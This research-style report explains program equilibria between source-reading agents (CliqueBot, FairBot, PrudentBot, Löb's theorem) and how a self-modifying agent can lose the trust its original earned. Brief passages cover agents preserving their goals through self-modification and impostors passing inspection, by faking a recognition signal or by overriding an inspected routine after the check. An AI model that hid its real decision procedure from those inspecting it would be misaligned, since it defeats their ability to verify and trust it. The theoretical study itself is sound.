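# Self-modification and cooperation: why an improved agent can lose the trust its original had

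## Cooperation that depends on knowing how the other agent decides

Some agents cooperate only because each knows how the other makes decisions. For instance, two computer programs may read each other's source code before they move, and each may cooperate because of what it finds. Self-modification, an agent's change to its own code, decision procedure or goals, puts this kind of cooperation at risk. The modified agent may be faster or better at prediction, but its partners inspected the original and may no longer have a reason to cooperate. The problem arises in the study of games between programs, in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants), and in work on agents that rewrite or replace themselves.

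### A game in which defection always pays

Most of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. In the game, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The game is "one-shot", meaning they play only once.

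| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gains one point by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Column, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Yet if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

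Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same payoffs and gives two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Defection also guarantees at least 1, while cooperation can yield 0. Howard considers dominance the most powerful of the arguments, and it certainly assumes the least, since Row can use it without knowing anything about Column. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that a defector in this game destroys 2 units of the other player's payoff to gain 1.

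Players who meet repeatedly can punish each other's defections in later rounds, and that threat can sustain cooperation. In a single game, there are no later rounds and no reputation to protect, so any cooperation has to depend on what each player knows about how the other decides.

### Reasoners who think alike

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport offered a reason to cooperate anyway. In Howard's restatement, both players are completely rational, each knows that the other is, and they face the same situation. They will therefore make the same choice, just as two good students working the same sum get the same answer. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so Row should cooperate. Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution.

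Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called reasoners superrational if their calculations include the fact that they belong to a group of superrational reasoners. Besides being rational, each must rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter denied that this involves any strange causation. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. A pupil who first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 does not change anyone else's answer, but only learns what the others probably wrote.

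He also tried the idea on twenty friends, with payoffs of $3, $1, $5 and $0. Each person made one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Some of the cooperators had not followed his argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The experiment can't settle whether the argument is valid, but it bears on the premise, because bright people given the same page did not reason alike, and even those who made the same choice reached it for different reasons.

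The philosophical objection is that even if two agents reason alike, this gives neither of them a reason to cooperate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, compares the game with a puzzle in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if it foresaw that the chooser would not take a visible thousand dollars. Lewis would take the thousand, because doing so cannot change whether the million is in the box. He treats a fellow prisoner as the same kind of predictor, a more or less faithful replica whose choice matches one's own but does not depend on it, and so he would defect however alike the two were. On this view, two similar reasoners may well make the same choice, but that choice will be to defect.

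Evidential and causal decision theorists can disagree about whether Row should cooperate. Let *p* be Row's estimate of the probability that Column's choice matches Row's, whichever choice Row makes. An evidential decision theorist weighs each option by what choosing it would indicate about the rest of the world, and so expects 2*p* from cooperating and *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, from defecting. On this calculation, cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 3/4. A causal decision theorist counts only what the choice would bring about. Column will cooperate with some probability *q* that Row cannot affect, so Row expects 2*q* from cooperating and 1 + 2*q* from defecting, which makes defecting better by one point for any *q*.

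The two theories can therefore disagree even when the agents aren't perfect twins. With Lewis's sums of a million and a thousand, they lead to opposite choices once the probability of a match is above 0.5005, only slightly better than chance. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it controversial, "to say the least", that knowing another agent has a similar mind is enough to justify cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders after decades of increasingly technical work.

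### Games between programs

Much of the dispute depends on imprecise words such as "rational" and "alike". Howard proposed replacing the players with computer programs that each receive the other's code as data, so that each player's knowledge of the other is exact. He credited the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

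Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the setting its name and its usual form. In a program game, each player submits a program, and a computer runs the programs, each of which can read the others' text. Every program must halt and output a move. The players then receive the payoffs for those moves from the game's ordinary payoff table. The construction relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

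A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. The programs (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) form one if no player *i* has an alternative *p*ᵢ′ with *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ′, …, *p*ₙ) > *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ), where *U*ᵢ is that player's expected payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. Two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, form a program equilibrium and earn 2 each. Being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium and earn 1 each. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others cannot prevent that player from getting, which is 1 in this game.

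Lewis's objection is also much weaker when players submit programs. A player's choice of program affects what the opponent does, because the opponent's program reads it, so even a strict causal reasoner can have grounds for submitting a cooperative one. Critch notes that the benefit comes through that reading, before the player's program has output its own cooperative move. The player also can't back out afterwards, because the submitted program simply runs. A person can announce a conditional intention and then ignore it when the time comes, a weakness that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in attempts to give ordinary players such strategies.

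All of this assumes that the other agent can see the real code. Nobody thinks people are that transparent, though firms and governments that have to deliberate in public may come somewhat closer.

### Self-modification and successors

In a program game as defined so far, the programs cannot change after the players submit them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines how an agent can change itself. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. At every step *t* it selects a pair (*ǎ*ₜ, *π*ₜ₊₁), where *ǎ*ₜ is an ordinary action in the world and *π*ₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose the next action. If it selects its present policy again, it stays unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function, the function that scores histories and so expresses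 its goals, and this changes its later behaviour.

Learning does not count as self-modification under Everitt and colleagues' definition. An agent with a fixed learning rule may respond differently as its history grows, but it is still following the same policy. In Howard's imaginary tournament, by contrast, any stored data that a program uses is part of the program, so a program that remembers its earlier opponents has changed its type. Neither convention is wrong, but cooperation depends on what the partner inspects. A partner that compares whole files will see a different program once the agent has stored new data, even though Everitt and colleagues would consider it the same agent with more experience.

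A successor is a later agent to which an earlier one hands over its decisions, whether by rewriting itself or by building a new program. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description for research on such handovers, calls the earlier agent the predecessor and notes that theorists usually picture the two as one agent at different times. Partners have little reason to care whether the two are the same agent, since they face new code either way. "Improved" here means only more capable, such as quicker or better at working out what others will do. An improved agent does not always earn more in its games with others.

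### Four ways of being the same agent

People say of an upgraded program that it is "still the same", and they can mean at least four things by it:

- The same text: the source code matches character for character.
- The same behaviour: given the same inputs, the two versions make the same moves.
- The same decision procedure: the rule that turns what the agent knows into a choice has not changed.
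- The same goals: the agent still ranks outcomes as it did before.

Adding a comment to an agent's source code changes the text but usually not the behaviour. (An exception is a program that compares its own text with other programs', because the comment may change which opponents it recognises.) Everitt and colleagues mention a more useful change, a rewrite that saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially identical. Partners that compare files would not recognise the faster version. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, instead studies programs that run their opponents' code to see what it does. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act the same.

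Two agents can use the same decision procedure without having the same program text, or behave alike without using the same procedure. Howard imagines two programs that differ almost everywhere but call an identical subroutine when they meet a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could recognise the shared subroutine and cooperate because of it. In Hofstadter's experiment, the friend who flipped a coin made the same move as a superrational player would have, but by a different procedure. A partner who had counted on superrational reasoning would have been lucky, and would have had no reason to expect the same move again.

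Two agents with the same goal may still be rivals. For example, two copies that each want the highest score for themselves have identical code but conflicting interests. Howard illustrates this by supposing that the players did share an interest, with each receiving the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 4 to each, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating would be best whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma. A partner also cannot simply infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues observe that, for an agent unable to modify itself, any policy is optimal under some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action fits the policy.

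Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that puzzles about identity, such as the ship whose planks have all been replaced, need a criterion for which kind of continuity counts, and that a system able to edit its own evaluators and self-models may edit that criterion too. This is less troubling in most games between agents, because the partner holds the test of whether the agent is still the same, and the agent's changes to itself don't affect that test. But when the test is part of the agent, as in a program whose code contains its own standard for recognising a copy, the agent may change the standard as it improves itself. The old and new versions can then disagree about whether they are alike.

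### What an improvement can remove

A self-modifying agent has more reason to preserve its goals than its code or decision procedure. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system share it. Everitt and colleagues confirm this in their model only for an agent that foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its present utility function. No comparable argument applies to the text of the code, and an agent has an obvious motive to replace its decision procedure when it finds one that looks better. Its partners may have relied on the code or procedure that it changes.

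An agent can therefore keep the same intentions, report them truthfully, and still lose its partners. For example, two agents might score 2 points each per game by cooperating because each recognises a certain feature in the other. If one improves and loses that feature, its unimproved partner will defect. The improved agent then scores 1 if it anticipates this and also defects, or 0 if it continues to cooperate, so the improvement must gain it more than one point per game elsewhere to be worthwhile. The partner may be an outsider, an unimproved copy, or the agent's own earlier version, which has to decide whether to leave the later version unmodified. Demski's *Understanding Trust* addresses this last question of trust. In each case, one must determine what the cooperation depended on and whether that survives the change.

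## A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself

The simplest thing a program can check about its opponent is whether the two of them are identical. CliqueBot checks nothing else:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's source code = my source code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Several people came up with this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered only when his own paper was about to go to press. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) also credits Tennenholtz and the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who presented it in 1998. Howard called the program MIRROR, Critch calls it IsMeBot, and Oesterheld calls it "Cooperate with Copies".

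Tennenholtz's proof that two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium takes a few lines. Suppose Column has submitted CliqueBot. If Row submits it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and Row gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets 1 at best. Row therefore can't gain by switching, and neither can Column. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back.

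CliqueBot also does well against a mix of opponents. Howard imagines a tournament with five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. A defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers who play differently in a population of CliqueBots will earn less than the residents and die out. Unconditional defection is not stable, because a few CliqueBots can enter a population of defectors, score as well as the residents against defectors, and score more against each other.

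### How a program can recognise its own text

A program cannot evaluate the line "opponent's source code = my source code" simply by containing a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this problem with a technique called quining.

Howard gives a version in plain English. The algorithm consists of instructions, *A*, followed by a copy of them in quotation marks, "*A*". The instructions tell the reader to check that the other algorithm begins with the quoted text and that the rest of it is the same text in quotation marks. A reader who follows them will accept only an exact copy of the algorithm. There is no infinite regress, because *A* refers to the quotation by its position and the reader uses the quotation twice, first to check the opponent's instructions and then to check the opponent's quotation.

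Howard also wrote the algorithm as a 37-line program in BASIC. The first eighteen lines contain the instructions, the next eighteen repeat them as data, and the last marks the end. The program reads its data twice, comparing it with the opponent's instructions on the first pass and with the opponent's data on the second.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. For any computable rule *h*(*x*, *y*), there is a program *e* that responds to every input *y* with *h*(*e*, *y*), as if it had received its own text along with the input. CliqueBot is the program *e* we get when *h*(*x*, *y*) is "cooperate" if *x* = *y* and "defect" otherwise. Some versions of the game avoid the difficulty by giving each program its own code, and Oesterheld notes that the same results hold either way.

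### What one comment does

Critch points out that the arrangement is fragile. If someone adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer skips) to a copy of IsMeBot, the original finds a difference between the two texts and defects.

The commented version's response to the original depends on whether its programmer also updated the text it checks for. Howard explains that anyone who inserts extra spaces into his BASIC program must also alter the matching line of data. If the programmer does this, the new version recognises its own copies and defects against the original, so the two get 1 each where they used to get 2. If the programmer forgets, the new version still checks for the old text. It then cooperates with the original, which defects and gets 3 points to its 0, and it defects against its own copies because their text contains the change. This version does worse than the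 updated one, even though it behaves exactly as the original does. Nakayama proves that every self-recognising program has a counterpart like this, with different text but identical behaviour, that the original exploits.

Critch notes that a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other, even though they implement the same idea. Howard foresaw a population divided into nearly identical types, each cooperating only with its own members, and remarked that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare the situation to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

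In games with more players, the consequences can be harsher. To sustain cooperation among any number of players, Tennenholtz has them all submit the same text, which includes instructions for punishing anyone who submits something else. Each program checks the other players' texts in order. When it finds one that differs from its own, it stops and makes the move that helps keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Suppose player 5 of ten adds a comment to the text. The other nine programs will punish player 5, but player 5's program will punish player 1, who has changed nothing, because player 1's text is the first it finds that differs from its own.

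### When an upgrade pays

An agent may have good reason to make itself faster or more capable. In an example invented for this report, a large population of identical CliqueBots meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each partner. An upgrade adds an amount *u* to every payoff its owner receives, perhaps because the upgraded agent wastes less computing time. The upgrade changes the agent's source code but not its rule for cooperating. A fraction *f* of the population has installed the same version of the upgrade.

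An upgraded agent meets another upgraded agent with probability *f* and gets 2 + *u*. Otherwise it meets an original, both defect, and it gets 1 + *u*. Its average is

2*f* + (1 − *f*) + *u* = 1 + *f* + *u*.

An original meets another original with probability 1 − *f* and gets 2, and otherwise gets 1, so its average is

2(1 − *f*) + *f* = 2 − *f*.

An agent does better by upgrading when 1 + *f* + *u* is greater than 2 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* > (1 − *u*)/2. If *u* is 0.4, *f* must be above 30%.

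| Share upgraded | Upgraded agent's average | Original's average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.86 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Almost all | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

If every agent upgraded, each would get 2.4 instead of 2. But the first agent to upgrade drops from 2 to 1.4, and upgrading remains a losing move until 30% of the population has done it. If agents upgrade one at a time, and only when it raises their own payoff, none will upgrade. The evolutionary stability that protects CliqueBots from defectors also keeps better versions of themselves from spreading. Even past the 30% threshold, the population's average payoff stays below 2 until 80% have upgraded, because upgraded and original agents don't cooperate with each other.

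A simultaneous upgrade avoids the loss, because no agent meets a partner with different text. This requires someone who can replace every copy at once, or a date on which all the copies switch. A smaller group can also go first if its members play mostly with each other. An upgraded agent that plays a share *s* of its games within the group gets 1 + *s* + *u* on average. If *u* is 0.4, this is more than the old payoff of 2 when *s* is above 60%.

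The threshold disappears if *u* is more than 1, since the upgrade then makes up for the lost cooperation even when nobody else has it. The calculation assumes that all upgraded agents have the same new text. If each agent finds its own improvement, or merely stores its own experience in its code, no two will match and each will get 1.4 however many of them improve. Once every agent has changed in this way, the whole population is more capable but earns less than before.

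### Lists of approved versions

An obvious repair is to give each program a list of versions to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues consider this, and add that the programmer should list only programs that will cooperate back. For an old version and a new one to cooperate, each must recognise the other. Quining also makes this possible, without each program having to contain the other's full text. Howard describes two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself.

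To put the improved version on the list, the author of the original needs its text, but an author who already had that text would have little reason to submit the original. Adding the improved version later changes the original's text, so it no longer matches its entry on everyone else's list. The owners could keep the list in a separate file that the programs don't compare, but then whoever controls the file decides who cooperates with whom. Barasz and colleagues object to lists partly because all the thinking about who deserves cooperation has to happen outside the program.

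A program can sometimes use a rule instead of a list to identify the programs it will cooperate with. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* defines a "kin-recognition player" as one that cooperates with any program that shares an ancestor with it. The paper constructs families of these players by padding, which means adding instructions from a fixed set to the end of a program, where they do not affect what it does. Each player checks whether its opponent's text consists of a common ancestor followed only by instructions from that set. The family is infinite, the test always finishes, and all the members cooperate with each other.

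This would handle the added comment, provided the rule counts comments as padding. It helps less with real improvements, because padding by definition does nothing. Nakayama suggests that a descendant's extra length might represent subroutines irrelevant to the part that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent could improve those. But someone has to define in advance which additions are harmless, and two families with different ancestors still defect against each other.

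### Recognition signals

Programs could look for an agreed signal, such as a particular string near the top of the file, instead of comparing whole texts. An agent could then rewrite everything else and remain recognisable. Howard mentions that in a tournament of repeated games, a program submitted by J. Graaskamp tried to recognise its twin from the way it played the first 56 moves. A single game has no earlier moves to go by, so the signal has to be in the code.

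Biologists call the same arrangement the green-beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them altruistic towards anyone else with the label. Howard notes that a mutant can have the beard without the altruism. Likewise, a program can include the agreed string and then defect. In a population that cooperates with any program that displays the string, an impostor gets 3 per game while honest programs get 2 from each other, so impostors will spread. Making the string a secret password helps only until someone reads the code of a program that contains it.

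Impostors can't fool CliqueBot because, as Howard puts it, the label is the gene itself. A program can't copy CliqueBot's whole text and still behave differently. A signal that is independent of the rest of the program survives an upgrade, but that independence also lets an impostor copy the signal without copying the behavior.

### A fixed cooperation routine

Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a compromise between matching whole texts and matching a signal. The programs could even keep records of earlier games, so long as they did not consult them when playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard introduces this design to answer the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so face no true dilemma. The design also suits an agent that improves itself. In the example above, a lone upgraded agent that kept the subroutine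 would get 2 + *u* from its first game onwards, with no threshold to cross.

This works only if the routine actually decides the move. A program could contain a perfect copy of the routine and never run it, in which case the routine is just another green beard. One precaution is to require the routine to come first in the file, so that it runs and returns its answer before any other code can act. Whether this is enough depends on the programming language. In Python, a later function definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so a few lines at the bottom of the file could override a routine at the top. The players would need to agree on a restricted language that prevents this. Such a restriction would fit in a program game, since Tennenholtz's proofs already use a very simple language without loops, but it might be hard to accept for an agent that also has other tasks.

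The rest of an agent can interfere more subtly by leaving the routine alone and changing the part that decides whether a situation counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the routine runs less often. If the agent can modify itself again after the inspection, it can also replace the routine before the game begins. An agent that freezes its way of playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can no longer improve it.

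### Testing for equal behaviour

Nakayama points out that no algorithm can determine in all cases whether two programs make the same moves against every possible program. A program therefore cannot always use this test to decide whether to cooperate, although comparing behaviour would seem better than comparing text, which matters only because it determines what a program does. The limit follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do.

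No program can always tell whether two players behave identically, even if every player has to halt. Suppose a perfect test existed, and we wanted to know whether some program *q* ever finishes. We could write a variant of the original player that first runs *q* for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's code. It then makes the original's move if *q* has not finished and the opposite move if it has. The variant always halts. If *q* runs forever, the variant and the original behave identically against everyone, but if *q* ever finishes, they differ against every opponent whose code is long enough. The test would therefore reveal whether *q* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every *q*.

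The theorem rules out only a test that is right about every program. A test can still accept the pairs it can verify as equivalent and treat all others as different, as Nakayama's test for kin does. A program that uses such a test will sometimes defect against an opponent that is equivalent to itself.

Equal behaviour is also a poor standard for this purpose. If two CliqueBots differ only by a comment, each cooperates with its own copies but not with the other's, so even a perfect test of equal behaviour would tell them apart. They follow the same kind of rule, but Nakayama uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can identify exactly which programs cooperate with their own kin.

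An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know only whether its opponent will cooperate in this game, not how it would behave against everyone. FairBot tries to prove that the opponent will cooperate. Oesterheld examined four programs that decide on this basis and showed that, with suitable settings, any two of them cooperate despite their different designs. CliqueBot defects against all four. An agent in a population of CliqueBots that adopts one of these more flexible programs therefore loses its partners, just as it would if it had added a comment. If flexibility is the only benefit, *u* is zero, and the agent gains from the change only after half the population has made it.

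## Programs that cooperate after proving or simulating what the other will do

CliqueBot compares programs as text, so it can lose a partner over a difference in a comment. A more tolerant program would predict its opponent's move. It could run the opponent's code and copy the resulting move, but if both programs did this, each run would start another and neither program would ever output a move. FairBot avoids the endless runs by looking for a proof of what its opponent will do. A later design does run its opponent's code, but it sometimes skips this step and cooperates, which eventually ends the chain of runs.

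### FairBot and Löb's theorem

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program will do and what PA itself can prove. FairBot refers to its own code by quining, as CliqueBot does. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

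Two FairBots with very long but finite proof searches cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, every one either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

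The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P be the statement, written in the language of PA, that PA has a proof of P. Let PA ⊢ P mean that PA really does prove P. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, PA can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P only if it can also prove P. This is surprising because □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it, which it seems PA should be able to prove for every P. When P is the false statement 0 = 1, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

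FairBot's code makes an implication of this kind provable, because it turns a proof of cooperation into cooperation. Suppose that two programmers have written FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ differently. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The proof has five lines:

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) and (□B → A). This comes from reading the code: FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if there is a proof of B.
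2. PA ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of both statements has a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). This joins line 3 to line 2.
5. PA ⊢ A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Only line 1 is about the programs. It requires that PA can verify, from each program's code, that a proof of the other's cooperation will make that program cooperate, so the two programs don't have to look alike.

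It matters that FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation rather than defection. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, that the argument works equally well with the two moves swapped. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. It looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default, but two copies of it will prove that they both defect. It does even worse against FairBot, which would cooperate only if it could prove that the new program's search will fail. PA can't prove this about any such search, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, so FairBot defects. For the same reason, the new program can't prove that FairBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. A FairBot that modified itself in this way to be more trusting would lose the cooperation it had.

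### What recoding leaves intact

Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or encode programs as numbers in different ways. They prove a more general result about agents they call modal, whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against the agent itself or against certain simpler programs. If PA proves that two opponents make the same move against every program, a modal agent makes the same move against both.

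The added comment therefore makes no difference to a FairBot, and neither does a faster algorithm if PA can prove that it produces the same moves. The first FairBot to upgrade would keep its 2 points and gain the benefit of the upgrade, whereas the first CliqueBot to upgrade in the earlier example lost its partners.

An upgrade that changes behaviour can't be safe with every possible partner. Barasz and colleagues show that if any two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent will cooperate with one of the two and defect against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, the program that always defects. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but other partners with unusual standards are easier to imagine.

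### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and defects against CooperateBot.

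The DefectBot test distinguishes FairBot from CooperateBot. If an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, just as CooperateBot does. A modal agent that considered only how its opponent would treat it could not tell the two bots apart, so it would have to cooperate with both.

The test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA+1 does. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests could not cooperate with another PrudentBot.

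A FairBot that turns itself into PrudentBot therefore keeps its FairBot partners and gains a point against each CooperateBot. Whether it should take that point is open to dispute. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which could mutate to make its host sicker but almost certainly won't, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Oesterheld, speaking to Filan, was less sure about exploiting CooperateBot. Its author may know the theory and choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot will then do badly whenever it meets the second program, which would cooperate with FairBot but not with PrudentBot.

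### Changing the proof system

FairBots can cooperate even when they use different formal systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that the systems share a core to which Löb's theorem applies, and that this core can prove that the other systems include it. An agent can therefore move from PA to PA+1 without losing the cooperation of its FairBot partners.

The systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1 will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. But that axiom is false, and a FairBot that uses it is exploitable. For example, a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 will always defect, but this FairBot can use its false axiom to prove that the program will cooperate, and so cooperate with it.

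PrudentBot is less tolerant of a partner that moves to a stronger system. Suppose a FairBot upgrades from PA to PA+1. It still defects against DefectBot, but proving this now requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. PrudentBot searches for a proof only in PA+1, finds none and defects. The upgraded FairBot can't prove that PrudentBot will cooperate, so it defects too, and each now gets 1 instead of 2. Filan concluded more generally that agents have to coordinate on their proof systems, because an agent that uses too strong a system becomes harder for others to prove things about.

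Barasz and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to have PrudentBot use a much stronger system, PA+*n*, for the DefectBot test. It can then accept more partners without becoming exploitable. But its programmer has to choose *n* in advance, and a partner may later exceed it. For any PrudentBot, there are also programs called WaitFairBots whose cooperation depends on the consistency of systems too strong for that PrudentBot to handle. The upgrading agent can avoid the problem by still using PA to decide whether to cooperate and using the stronger system only for its other work.

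### Proof search with a budget

FairBot, as defined so far, isn't really a program. No algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof, and a search that finds nothing may go on forever. Critch gives each FairBot a budget. FairBot*ₖ* checks proofs up to

*k* + *G*(length of the opponent's code)

characters long, and defects if it finds nothing. The author chooses the number *k*, and *G* is an increasing function that allows longer proofs about longer opponents.

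Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which is needed because a limited search can miss a proof that exists but is too long. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two copies of FairBot*ₖ* cooperate". Suppose we can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then we can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, provided *f* grows fast enough. This works because writing *k* takes only about log *k* digits, so the necessary proofs lengthen slowly as *k* grows. FairBot*ₖ*'s limit on proof length is at least *k*, which grows much faster, so the proof eventually fits. Below the threshold, the searches may find no proof, in which case both programs defect.

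Critch also shows that this works for agents other than FairBots. An agent *Aₖ* is *G*-fair if one can prove that it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within the budget above, that its opponent will cooperate with it. For any two *G*-fair agents *A* and *B*, there is a threshold *r* such that *Aₘ* and *Bₙ* cooperate whenever *m* and *n* are both greater than *r*. The agents don't need the same budget or any shared code.

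The theorem requires *G* to grow fast enough. If the proof system encodes its own proofs efficiently, *G*(ℓ) = 7ℓ² meets Critch's conditions. A partner that used this function would allow proofs of up to *k* plus 7 million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters. If the opponent grew to 10,000 characters, the limit would rise to *k* plus 700 million. Finding a proof by trying every possible text would take vastly more steps than the proof has characters. Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations might be too long to be practical. Filan and Oesterheld treat the proofs as a stand-in for the well-founded beliefs that real agents might have about each other.

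An agent can change almost anything about itself and keep the cooperation of its old *G*-fair partner, as long as it remains *G*-fair and the threshold *r* stays low enough. But *r* depends on both programs, and the old partner's budget *m* was fixed before the upgrade. If the upgrade raises *r* above *m*, the theorem no longer guarantees cooperation. An enormous budget may let the improved agent prove much more about its partner, but it doesn't help the partner prove anything about the improved agent.

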